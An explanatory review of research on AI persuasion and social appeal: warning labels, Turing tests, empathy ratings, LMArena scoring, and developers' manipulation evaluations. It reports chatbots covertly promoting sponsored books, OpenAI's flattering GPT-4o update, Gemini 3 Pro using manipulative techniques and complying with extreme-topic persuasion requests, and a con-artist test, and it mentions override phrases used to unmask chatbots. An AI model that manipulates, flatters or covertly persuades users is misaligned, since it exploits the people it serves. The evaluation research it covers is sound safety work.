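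Warning people that a chatbot may be trying to persuade them seems to work much better than labeling its messages as AI-written. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans talked to a chatbot that usually argued against their political views. Some first read a short warning that such models can be "prompted" to persuade and may present one side of an issue. The warning reduced the change in their attitudes by 48% (95% interval 37% to 59%). Also telling people which side the chatbot would take had no measurable further effect, and the warning didn't significantly lower their trust in AI in general.

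This matters for comparisons over time because people could learn the same lesson outside an experiment. If news reports and experience taught most people that chatbots may have an agenda, the same model could score about half as high as before. Halving the score is a large effect for a few sentences of warning, but participants read them immediately before the conversation, and a vague memory of a news story may protect people less.

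Warnings helped less when people were choosing a book. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a fifth of a catalogue as sponsored, then let 2,012 regular ebook readers pick a book from it to receive.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% |
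| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% |

The fall from 61.2% to 55.5% could be due to chance. When Salvi and colleagues later told participants which books had been sponsored and let them swap their book for a dollar, the share who kept it fell by only about five percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot. The shoppers may have been less resistant than Orchinik and Rand's participants because they had no opinion to defend. They wanted a book anyway, and a sponsored one could suit them well.

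People who notice that a chatbot is trying to persuade them can also stop using it. In Velez's experiment, users of the covert chatbot found it slightly more biased than the control group found theirs, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They hadn't sent significantly fewer messages by the end of the eight weeks. If they eventually left, the chatbot would reach fewer people, but an experiment that pays participants to talk to a chatbot wouldn't detect this.

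### Different models, prompts and topics

Results vary so much between experiments that a change over time can be hard to spot. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared AI with human persuaders. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour, which is indistinguishable from zero. But about 76% of the variation between the results could not be explained by chance, so the average combines studies in which AI did clearly better with others in which it did worse.

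Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the variation by the model, the topic and whether people could reply. These factors accounted for 82% of it, but the team had only 12 results and warns that the analysis may fit them too closely. In one of their estimates, the GPT-3 generation even came out as more persuasive than GPT-4. They searched for studies up to May 2025, so the newest model included was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

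Chen, Kalla and Le compared models more directly by testing them on the same issues at the same time. Their two experiments had 19,145 participants and covered two issues, raising the American minimum wage and giving illegal immigrants access to cheaper college tuition. In the second experiment, in November 2025, they instructed each chatbot either simply to persuade or to persuade by relying on information. The table shows how many percentage points each combination of chatbot and instruction added to the share of people on the chatbot's side.

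| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 ranks first with one prompt and last with the other. The estimates have standard errors of two to five points, so the exact order is uncertain, but GPT-4.1 also did worse with the information prompt in the first experiment. Hackenburg's team gave all its models an information-based prompt in the experiments on attitudes, so some of them might have done better with a different prompt.

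The effect also depends on the topic and the side argued. All four models had larger effects when they argued for the two policies than when they argued against them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect was 26.2 points when arguing for and 11.8 when arguing against. But the chatbots always opposed the participant's own view, so the two figures come from different people, and supporters of these policies may be harder to persuade than opponents. In Hackenburg's experiments, AI's lead over people ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across the ten issues.

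Findings also differ on what makes AI persuasive. Chen and colleagues had a model rate 4,790 conversations for their use of ten strategies. Citing sources and numbers had no clear link with changes of opinion, while urging people to act had the strongest link. The result for sources and numbers seems to conflict with Hackenburg's finding about claims, but rating how prominent evidence is differs from counting claims. The link with urging action may arise because a chatbot suggests steps such as signing a petition only after the user has begun to agree.

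AI's average lead over people was close to zero in the studies up to May 2025 and several points in Hackenburg's experiments a year later. Better models probably explain part of the difference, since some of the earlier studies used GPT-3. But many of those studies also gave people one short message to read, while Hackenburg's participants had a conversation in which AI could write nearly 300 words at a time. When that advantage was removed, the 2026 models only matched the coached debaters.

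## Ratings of chatbots as conversation partners

A chatbot can change someone's mind only if that person is willing to talk to it. Researchers measure social abilities like this by whether people take the chatbot for a human, feel understood by it, prefer its answers to a rival's, or want to talk to it again. A chatbot can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, and people's reactions can change as they get used to chatbots.

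### Passing for human

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether it could pass for a person in a typed conversation. In the standard version of the Turing test, an interrogator exchanges messages with two witnesses, a person and a machine, and decides which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2026) ran this version with 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific for their paper *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. Interrogators had up to five minutes, with both conversations shown side by side, and a typical game had eight messages.

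Some models received minimal instructions. Others were also told to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen later repeated the test with 205 Prolific participants and a fixed 15 minutes per game. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human, and guessing would produce a rate of 50%.

| System | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
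|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal instructions | 28% | 42% | not tested |
| LLaMa-3.1, minimal instructions | 26% | 47% | not tested |
| ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot | 18% | 27% | 17% |

A model passes if its score isn't significantly below 50%, and every model with the persona passed. This rule is lenient in small studies, which can easily miss a real difference. GPT-4.5 would have passed without this leniency, since interrogators chose it over the real person nearly three times out of four. Including ELIZA gives a partial check on whether interrogators were trying, because if they couldn't recognise it either, they probably weren't.

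GPT-5 scored 16 points below GPT-4.5 with Prolific participants. LLaMa, which hadn't changed, also scored nine points lower in the later test, and ELIZA scored 11 points lower. Either of these falls could be chance, but together they suggest that part of GPT-5's lower score came from the test and not the model. Interrogators had three times as long to talk in the later test. They may also have learned more about chatbots in the meantime, but the comparison can't show this because the time limit changed too.

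In the five-minute tests, LLaMa with the persona fooled 65% of Prolific interrogators but only 45% of students. The students could ask each other about lunch spots on campus or the latest slang, but they also did better with almost every other line of questioning, so local knowledge probably doesn't fully explain the gap.

### What interrogators expect a machine to be like

Jones and Bergen argue that the Turing test measures how closely a witness matches the interrogator's idea of a human, or how little it matches their idea of an AI. This would explain how a machine can be judged human more often than real people are. It would also explain why some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human, including one who wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude."

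An outdated idea of AI can make interrogators do worse than guessing. For *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran a three-party test in Finnish in May 2026 with ChatGPT 5.2 and 36 participants. They predicted that the model would fail, partly because everyday spoken Finnish differs greatly from written Finnish. Instead, 17 interrogators identified the human, 16 chose the model, and three were too unsure to count either way.

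The interrogators also gave a verdict and a reason after each question, 178 times in all. In 23 of these verdicts, they cited colloquial language as a sign of a human. Two were right and 15 were wrong, because the more colloquial reply usually came from the model. In earlier games of this kind, where people tried to pass as members of a group they didn't belong to, language had been the most reliable clue.

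If Finns learn that chatbots can write slang, the same model could score lower next year. But that knowledge alone wouldn't have been enough for interrogators to reliably identify the model. Without those 23 verdicts, they were right 64 times and wrong 55 times, which is still close to guessing. Because the sample is small, the interrogators' true accuracy could plausibly have been anywhere from about 35% to 68%, so the model's pass is weaker evidence than GPT-4.5's.

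The design of a test can change the result as much as the audience does. In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) tested a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, in two ways, with instructions to act human in both. When people chatted with only the model for two minutes, 44% recognised it as AI. When other people chatted with the model and a human side by side for five minutes, and could earn a bonus for a correct answer, 71% recognised the model as AI.

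The two percentages aren't fully comparable. Everyone in the single-chat version was talking to the AI, so a participant who suspected everybody would have scored 100%. A side-by-side choice removes this response bias. Rahimov and colleagues also changed the length, pay and instructions together, so they can't tell which change made the difference. They criticized Jones and Bergen for offering no reward for accuracy, but that criticism still applies to the 15-minute test, and more motivated interrogators might have done better.

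### Whether experienced interrogators do better

Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots predicted interrogators' accuracy in any of Jones and Bergen's three tests. By contrast, people who often wrote with AI were almost perfect at recognising AI articles (see the section on recognising and labelling AI work). The persona may explain the difference, because a short message full of slang contains few of the words that give away an AI article.

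People more familiar with AI did do better at telling AI speech from human speech. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded volunteers talking to nine voice systems and asked 397 people to judge whether the second speaker in each recording was human. Those most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the least familiar. Younger people also did better, so age may explain part of this difference. None of the nine systems was judged human more than 31% of the time, and the team found that tone and emotion revealed them as machines more than their words did. The systems date from 2025, and newer ones may not have the same flaws.

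Practice may help people detect AI more than general experience does. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026), middle-school students played a group chat game in which each student had an AI double that imitated them. The students voted on who was AI and learned the answers at the end. The share of votes that correctly went to an AI rose from 79.3% on the first day to 86.7% on the second, even though the doubles had more personal information by then. Two researchers who read the full transcripts were about equally accurate for both days (92%), so the task probably hadn't become easier.

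The students also changed their methods. On the second day, 15% of messages used things an AI couldn't know, such as the colour of the wall, up from 3%. But the improvement could be chance (p = 0.10), and the scores are less impressive than they look. In a game with three students and three AIs, a student who voted at random for one of the other five players would be right 60% of the time, and students could easily recognise their own doubles.

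Interrogators could also learn to jailbreak chatbots. Jones and Bergen's interrogators were most accurate when they typed something strange or used a standard phrase for overriding a chatbot's instructions, though few tried either. If such tricks became common knowledge, pass rates would fall until developers trained their models to resist them. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes a group version of the test with 17 people and 19 models, and proposes repeating such experiments to monitor how models develop. The results would also reflect changes in the interrogators' skill.

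### Empathy, with and without a label

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments in which 556 people compared replies to descriptions of someone's good or bad experience. Participants rated AI's replies as more compassionate than those of selected human writers. This remained true when the human writers were trained crisis responders, and when participants knew which replies came from AI.

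These participants judged replies to somebody else, whereas those in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin, Perry and colleagues, 2025) received replies to their own emotional situations. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, AI wrote every reply, but the researchers labelled some as written by humans. People found the replies labelled as human more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The label mattered mainly for replies that expressed shared feelings and care.

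*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which participants described a difficult situation and received replies. They felt better understood by AI's replies than by human ones, but gave any reply a lower rating if it was labeled as AI. A chatbot's lead over people therefore depends on whether raters are told it is a chatbot.

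The label doesn't always matter. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) reports an experiment on relationship advice in which participants rated AI's advice above human advice whichever label it carried. People may care mostly that advice is useful, while sympathy loses some of its value if nobody feels it. That would fit Rubin's finding about shared feelings, though the two teams' methods also differed in other ways.

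Ratings of human replies can change as well. Some of Rubin's participants suspected that AI was involved in a reply presented as human, and they rated it as less empathic. If people came to suspect the same of messages from friends and counsellors, human replies would lose some of their advantage, as unlabelled news articles might.

A chatbot's ratings also depend on which human writers it is compared with. Wenger and colleagues describe a study in which health professionals, who weren't told who wrote each answer, preferred a chatbot's answers to medical questions over doctors' answers in 78.6% of 585 cases. The doctors had been answering strangers on a Reddit forum, and might have written differently to their own patients.

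People can rate a chatbot's sympathy highly and still prefer to seek sympathy from a human. Wenger and colleagues had participants choose repeatedly between two decks of replies, truthfully labeled "HUMAN" and "AI". Across four studies, people chose the human deck more often but gave higher ratings to the AI replies when they chose them. Some of the difference in ratings may be due to selection, because people could pick AI when they expected to like it. Even so, a developer who measured only ratings would overestimate demand, while measuring only choices would underestimate how much people liked the replies.

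### How votes become a rating

Developers often compare chatbots by asking people which of two answers they prefer. On LMArena, the best-known site for this, a visitor types a request and sees replies from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for one of them or declares a tie, and then learns their names. LMArena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which is Luce's rule from the bookshop example applied to two options. If R stands for a model's rating,

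P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Suppose chatbot A wins 64% of its votes against chatbot B. The difference between their ratings is 400 × log₁₀(0.64 / 0.36), or about 100 points. A and B could be rated 1,400 and 1,300, or 1,100 and 1,000, because the formula uses only the difference. A rating of 1,400 therefore has no meaning without the other chatbots' ratings. If every chatbot improved by the same amount, all the ratings could stay the same.

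A new model can change the rating gap between two older models if a single number can't describe how good each model is. Suppose A and B win equally often against each other. A new model, C, then beats A 64% of the time but B only half the time, perhaps because C has A's style but does it better. If each pair receives the same number of votes, the best-fitting ratings put A about 33 points below B, even though A hasn't changed and still wins half its votes against B.

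Style can also raise a rating. If voters prefer A's answers to B's 55% of the time on content alone, A leads by 35 points. If A's developer then adds headings, emoji and a warmer tone, and these multiply A's odds of winning by 1.3, A wins 61% of votes and leads by 80 points, although its answers contain nothing new. LMArena offers an adjustment called style control, which estimates how much length and formatting affect votes and removes that effect from the ratings, but warmth and flattery are harder to count.

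In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversation, on LMArena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes. It reached second place, while the public version later ranked far lower. The votes accurately reflected what voters liked, but most people couldn't use the experimental version.

LMArena's reference audience is the people who choose to visit a site for comparing chatbots, and it can change from month to month. If voters tire of emoji, a model that uses many will lose points to its rivals. Even if old models stay on the site, whether voters in 2024 would have agreed with current voters can't be determined from the ratings.

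### Flattery and approval

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised poor ideas and agreed with almost anything, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened its safeguards against flattery. Trial users had seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because the other results were good.

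The episode is an example of Goodhart's law, and it also shows that approval can change over time. A user rating one reply may enjoy being told that a business plan is brilliant, but later be annoyed by the tenth compliment or by the plan's failure. Trials that count thumbs-up ratings over a few days will mostly measure the initial enjoyment.

People might stop rewarding flattery if they learned to recognise it. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues tested whether a warning could teach them this in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (June 2026). In the study, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. The banner above the chat had four versions. One gave no warning, one said only that the chatbot was AI, one warned that it might agree with users even when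 they were wrong, and one added to that warning that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The banner that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect. The two warnings about flattery made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective and want to use it again less, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. The warnings didn't reliably make people less sure they had been in the right, or more willing to apologise or make amends. People felt just as understood and cared for with a warning as without one.

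Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see a flattering chatbot without reducing its influence. Their study is good evidence that warnings do little, but weaker evidence that they affect people's opinions of the chatbot more than people's opinions of themselves. The two warnings lowered people's belief that they were in the right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations. Those effects could be due to chance, but they aren't much smaller than the 0.11 effect on ratings of the chatbot's objectivity. The study also had no group that used an ordinary chatbot, so the researchers relied on earlier experiments to show that flattery influences people.

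In Orchinik and Rand's experiment, described in the previous section, a warning halved the effect of political chatbots. Participants were defending views they already held, whereas a flattering chatbot tells people what they would like to believe. People who grow wary of chatbots might therefore resist their arguments much sooner than their praise.

For a developer, the risk is that users' approval of a model stops reflecting its influence on them. If warnings or news reports made users more suspicious of flattery, a flattering model's ratings could fall while it affected their decisions as much as before. The ratings would then make the model look less powerful than it had been.

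### Keeping people company for weeks

Most of the ratings so far come from a single conversation, often with a system that participants had never used. People may enjoy that conversation because the system is new to them. To find out how much they enjoy it once the novelty fades, researchers have to randomly assign people to different chatbots and follow them for weeks, asking separately how much they enjoy each chat, whether they want more, and how they are doing in the rest of their lives.

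*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk et al., 2025) reports randomised trials with 3,532 people, including one that lasted a month. Kirk and colleagues adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking, meaning inclined to act like a companion. Participants found the relationship-seeking versions appealing at first, but the appeal declined with repeated use. Over the same period, signs of attachment and people's intention to seek AI companionship in future both grew. A month of use brought no discernible benefit to participants' psychological and social health.

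Enjoyment and wanting therefore moved in opposite directions. A developer who tracked ratings of each conversation would conclude that people were losing interest in the companion, while one who tracked attachment would conclude the opposite. Neither measure would show whether the companion benefited them. Appeal and attachment both peaked at a moderate level of relationship-seeking, so making a chatbot warmer than that could lower its score.

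With Wenger's card decks, people liked AI's replies but preferred to choose a human. This seems to be the opposite of Kirk's pattern, but Wenger's participants were choosing between sources of sympathy in a short experiment, whereas Kirk's had spent weeks with one chatbot and had begun to form a habit. A test of first choices would miss people who avoid a chatbot at first but become attached to it later.

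The amount of use is a poor substitute for these measures. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use as well as resulted from it. When researchers pay people to chat, as Velez's team did, message counts can't measure how much people want to talk.

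Chatbots may also change the standard that people apply to each other. Ibrahim and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which conversations with flattering AI left people less satisfied with their real social lives. If this happens widely, people will rate chatbots higher relative to friends because they enjoy their friends less.

Repeated exposure also affects single-session tests. In early 2023, many volunteers were talking to a capable chatbot for almost the first time, and some of their enthusiasm probably came from the novelty. Volunteers in late 2026 may have had hundreds of such conversations. If appeal declines with use, as it did in Kirk's trials, they could rate the same model lower than the 2023 volunteers did, even in their first session with it. Some might also be more attached to chatbots than anyone was in 2023, and ratings of how pleasant the conversation was wouldn't show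 this.

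## How developers test persuasion, and how tests can stay comparable over time

Some AI developers test how well their models can persuade or manipulate people, and use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), for example, includes a test of harmful manipulation alongside tests on weapons and cybersecurity. A change in the public could distort such results more or less, depending on what the developer compares its models with.

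### OpenAI's comparison with Reddit

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with 4 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, from 2025, explains how the company turned the forum into a test. OpenAI collected posts along with persuasive replies that people had written, and had its models write replies too. Human evaluators then saw a post with either a human or an AI reply and graded the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. OpenAI gathered 3,000 of these grades and reported the result as a percentile:

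percentile = 100 × P(a random AI reply gets a higher grade than a random human reply)

GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, reached the 38th percentile of Reddit users for persuasiveness, according to the Ars Technica article *OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit users*. The o1-mini model reached the 77th in September 2024. When OpenAI published the o3-mini system card, three models were between the 80th and 90th, and the company said it would expect a clearly superhuman model to be far above the 95th.

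The article's headline is easy to misread. The test compared replies rather than Reddit users, and evaluators graded how persuasive each reply seemed. OpenAI didn't measure whether the replies changed anyone's opinion, so a percentile of 82 doesn't mean that the model would persuade 82% of readers.

The percentile also depends on people having written the human replies, which is becoming harder to guarantee. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, mention an undisclosed study of AI persuasion on r/ChangeMyView that raised serious ethical concerns, so at least some of the forum's recent replies came from AI. Suppose a model beats 80% of the replies that people wrote, but only half of those by an equally good model. If AI wrote a share s of the replies in the comparison,

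percentile = 80 × (1 − s) + 50 × s

With s at 30%, the model falls from the 80th percentile to the 71st even though it hasn't changed. People who polish their own replies with AI could also lower the percentile, and their replies would be harder to find and remove.

OpenAI could prevent this by using only replies from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but the evaluators would still change over time. An evaluator in 2026 might find an argument from 2019 stale, or mark down a reply because it sounds like a chatbot. A percentile also leaves little room to show progress near the top, since a model at the 90th percentile can gain at most ten more points however much it improves.

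### Persuasion at OpenAI since April 2025

In the o3-mini system card, OpenAI rated the model "Medium" for persuasion, which was then one of the risks covered by its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities. A "Critical" rating would have meant that the model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) on 15 April 2025. The new version tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates models on these three. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. A critic writing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objected that persuasion wasn't even among the framework's "Research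 Categories", which cover possible severe risks that OpenAI is still studying. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as an issue for society and regulators, or as part of its existing usage rules.

OpenAI has since returned to the subject in a different policy, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and EU rules. The framework lists harmful manipulation, including election interference, as one of four systemic risks. It defines capability tiers for the other three risks but not for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand.

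There is a good argument for monitoring misuse. The harm from an influence campaign depends on how many people it reaches, which no test of a model's arguments can measure. OpenAI was already worried in the o3-mini period that AI could make persuasive content almost free to produce. But monitoring starts only after release, and a company that finds a thousand fake accounts still doesn't know how many people they persuaded. It also can't tell from misuse reports alone whether its newest model is more persuasive than the last one.

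### Google DeepMind's capability level

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks (Google DeepMind, 2025). A model reaches the "critical capability level" if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe additional harm could reasonably follow. The company keeps this definition in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) but still calls it exploratory. It also sets alert thresholds that should give warning before a model reaches this level.

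Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test on 610 British volunteers. A group of 421 talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments on one side of the issue. The chatbots changed more beliefs and behaviour than the flashcards did on most measures. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not significantly more effective, and the results were not close to the alert thresholds.

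A study of this size could easily miss a real improvement. Even if all 421 people had talked to each model, the margin of error on the difference between two success rates near 50% would be about seven percentage points either way.

### Manipulative techniques and their success

The company later extended the method in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people: 3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. The paper defines manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information.

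The studies covered public policy, investment and health supplements. Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that favoured one side, while the rest talked with the model for at least five exchanges. The model also argued for one side, but kept this goal hidden. It had explicit instructions to use particular manipulative techniques in half of these conversations, and instructions not to deceive people or invent information in the other half.

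Afterwards, participants gave their view again and decided whether to act on it. They could sign a petition or ask to see an adviser, and they could give up part of a cash bonus to support a cause, invest, or try a supplement. The researchers revealed at the end that the organisations, funds and supplements were fictitious. The table shows where the results differed significantly.

| Subject | Strengthened their existing view | Changed sides | Took an action |
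|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both AI versions beat the cards | Both beat the cards | Both beat the cards on petitions, but not on donations |
| Investment | Both beat the cards, and explicit instructions did best | Both beat the cards | Both beat the cards on investing the bonus, but not on seeking advice |
| Health | AI without explicit instructions did worse than the cards | AI with explicit instructions did best | No difference |

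In the conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique when it had explicit instructions, compared with 8.8% when it didn't. But the two versions did not differ significantly in how many people they persuaded. A developer who only counted manipulative replies would have judged one version more than three times as dangerous as the other. Both versions could produce many arguments quickly, which seemed to matter most in Hackenburg's experiments. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the frequency of manipulative behaviour doesn't consistently predict its success, though explicit instructions did make the model more successful in some of the investment and health results.

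Indian participants also responded differently from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. This is good evidence that a company shouldn't switch countries from one year's test to the next. It is weaker evidence that AI is more or less effective at manipulating Indians than British or American people, because the comparisons measured how often people changed their views or acted, not how much AI added to the effect of the cards.

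King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, warns that behaviour in these experiments doesn't necessarily predict behaviour in the real world. King also reports that success on one topic didn't predict success on another, so a company repeating a test would need to keep the same topics as well as the same countries.

Google DeepMind's framework measures additional harm relative to a world without generative AI. Researchers can keep AI text off their cards, but by 2026 they can hardly find volunteers who have never encountered AI-written arguments. This could lower a model's score for getting people to change sides, because the score excludes anyone those arguments have already persuaded.

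### Tests without a human audience

Developers can keep changes in the public from affecting persuasion tests by using a model as the target instead of a person. In OpenAI's MakeMePay test, one model plays a con artist and GPT-4o plays somebody who has just received $100. A version of o3-mini without safety mitigations obtained a payment in 79% of 1,000 conversations, but it collected only 9% of the available money, or about $11 per payment. News about scams doesn't change GPT-4o, so developers can test later models against the same target.

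Using a model as the target keeps scores comparable over time only if the developer archives one exact version of it. "GPT-4o" has referred to several versions, including the flattering April 2025 update, which might have been easier to con. The larger problem is that MakeMePay scores wouldn't change even if real people became twice as good at recognising scams. Models also behave differently with simulated people. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often with them than with real participants.

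Anthropic tested whether a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an influence campaign by itself. According to the company's *System Card* (September 2026), the model scored in the range associated with Anthropic's "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated and the test appeared to be saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between strong models. The simulated audience was fixed, which kept the test stable, but the company still couldn't tell whether the model had become dangerous to people.

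A researcher can also measure features of the text, such as the number of factual claims per conversation. If the counting method doesn't change, a transcript should get the same count every year. The count predicted persuasiveness well in Hackenburg's experiments, but that link could weaken if audiences stop being impressed by long lists of claims. Akbulut's results are a reason for caution, because manipulative techniques also seem like an obvious sign of danger. Claim counts are more useful for finding out why a score changed. If a model makes as many claims as before but persuades fewer people, the cause is more likely to be a change in the audience than in the model.

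Kowal and colleagues, from the research organisation FAR.AI and several universities, measure whether a model tries to persuade. Their test has 600 topics in six categories, from harmless facts to incitement to violence. They tell the model to persuade a simulated user of a statement that the user starts with little or no belief in. Another model then judges whether each message is an attempt to persuade, and human annotators mostly agreed with its judgements. An attempt counts even if it would convince nobody, so the test doesn't need a human audience, which avoids exposing volunteers to terrorist propaganda.

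*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT and Claude models almost never complied with requests to persuade on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. Google DeepMind had found the same model to be well short of its alert thresholds. The two results are compatible because the paper tested whether models would attempt persuasion, while Google DeepMind measured how effectively the model influenced people on ordinary topics. Google DeepMind tests safeguards on subjects such as terrorism separately. Testing attempts is the better way to find out whether safeguards work, but it can't show how much harm a model would do if somebody removed them, since a model that always refuses might be extremely persuasive once it stopped refusing.

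None of these alternatives can replace human volunteers for testing whether a model can change people's minds. Developers can use the alternatives to screen new versions cheaply, and run human tests less often but with more participants.

### Human tests that researchers can repeat

To compare AI with human persuaders, researchers should randomly assign volunteers to one or the other during the same weeks, as Hackenburg's team did. A news story that changes opinions will then affect both groups. But human persuaders change from year to year, especially if they start using AI to prepare, so researchers need to record the persuaders' training and tools and keep the transcripts.

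Researchers should also describe the volunteers fully, including their ages, initial opinions, country, language and payment, and when and on which site they were recruited and tested. The description should say how often they use chatbots and whether they have already heard the arguments. Suppose a chatbot moves people who use AI every day by 6 points and everyone else by 12. If half the volunteers are daily users, the average effect is 9 points. If three quarters are daily users in a later test, it falls to 7.5, even though nobody has become harder to persuade. A researcher who recorded people's experience with AI could give the two groups equal weight in both tests and get 9 each time. Researchers should ideally ask about this experience before the conversation, because the conversation could affect the answers. Akbulut and colleagues asked about AI literacy and trust afterwards.

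Repeating a test with an AI label, a human label and no label would show whether people have begun to assume that unlabelled persuaders are AI, as it would for news articles. Researchers could also add a group that reads Orchinik and Rand's warning about chatbots with an agenda. If the warning made less difference over time, the public might have learned elsewhere that chatbots can have an agenda.

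Velez's experiment shows why researchers should report reach separately from the effect per contact. A chatbot that moves people by 10 points and reaches 10% of voters shifts average opinion by 1 point. If its effect per contact falls to 7 points but its reach rises to 30%, the average shift more than doubles, to 2.1 points. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which a large group of experts wrote for governments, makes a similar distinction. It concluded that AI-generated content can be as effective as human writing at changing beliefs in experiments, but that real-world use of AI for manipulation, though documented, was not yet widespread. The report came out before Hackenburg's experiments, in which AI did better than people.

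### A worked example with an anchor

These records can't directly show how much the audience's response has changed. To measure that, researchers need an *anchor item*, which is material that they show again, unchanged, to later audiences. It can be an archived message or an old model with the same instructions and limits on length and speed. The messages that Gallegos and colleagues tested in July 2024 would be good candidates.

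The following numbers are invented for illustration. A developer measures a model's persuasive effect in year one, then tests the same model again in year three alongside a new one.

| | Year one | Year three |
|---|---|---|
| Old model (the anchor) | 10 points | 7 points |
| New model | did not exist | 11 points |

A developer who hadn't retested the old model would report a small improvement:

raw gain = 11 − 10 = 1 point

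The retest separates this into two parts:

audience shift = 7 − 10 = −3 points

model gain = 11 − 7 = 4 points

With the same audience, the new model is 4 points more persuasive than the old one, but the audience has become 3 points harder to persuade. Adding those 3 points back to the new model's score suggests that it would have scored 14 in year one.

The model gain is more reliable than the audience shift, because it comes entirely from people randomly assigned in year three. The audience shift is valid only if the developer recruited both audiences in the same way and the old model, the chat interface and the questions have all stayed the same. If each score has a standard error of 1 point and the errors are independent, the 95% margin of error is about 2.8 points for both the shift and the gain. The estimate of 14 combines three scores, so its margin is about 3.4 points.

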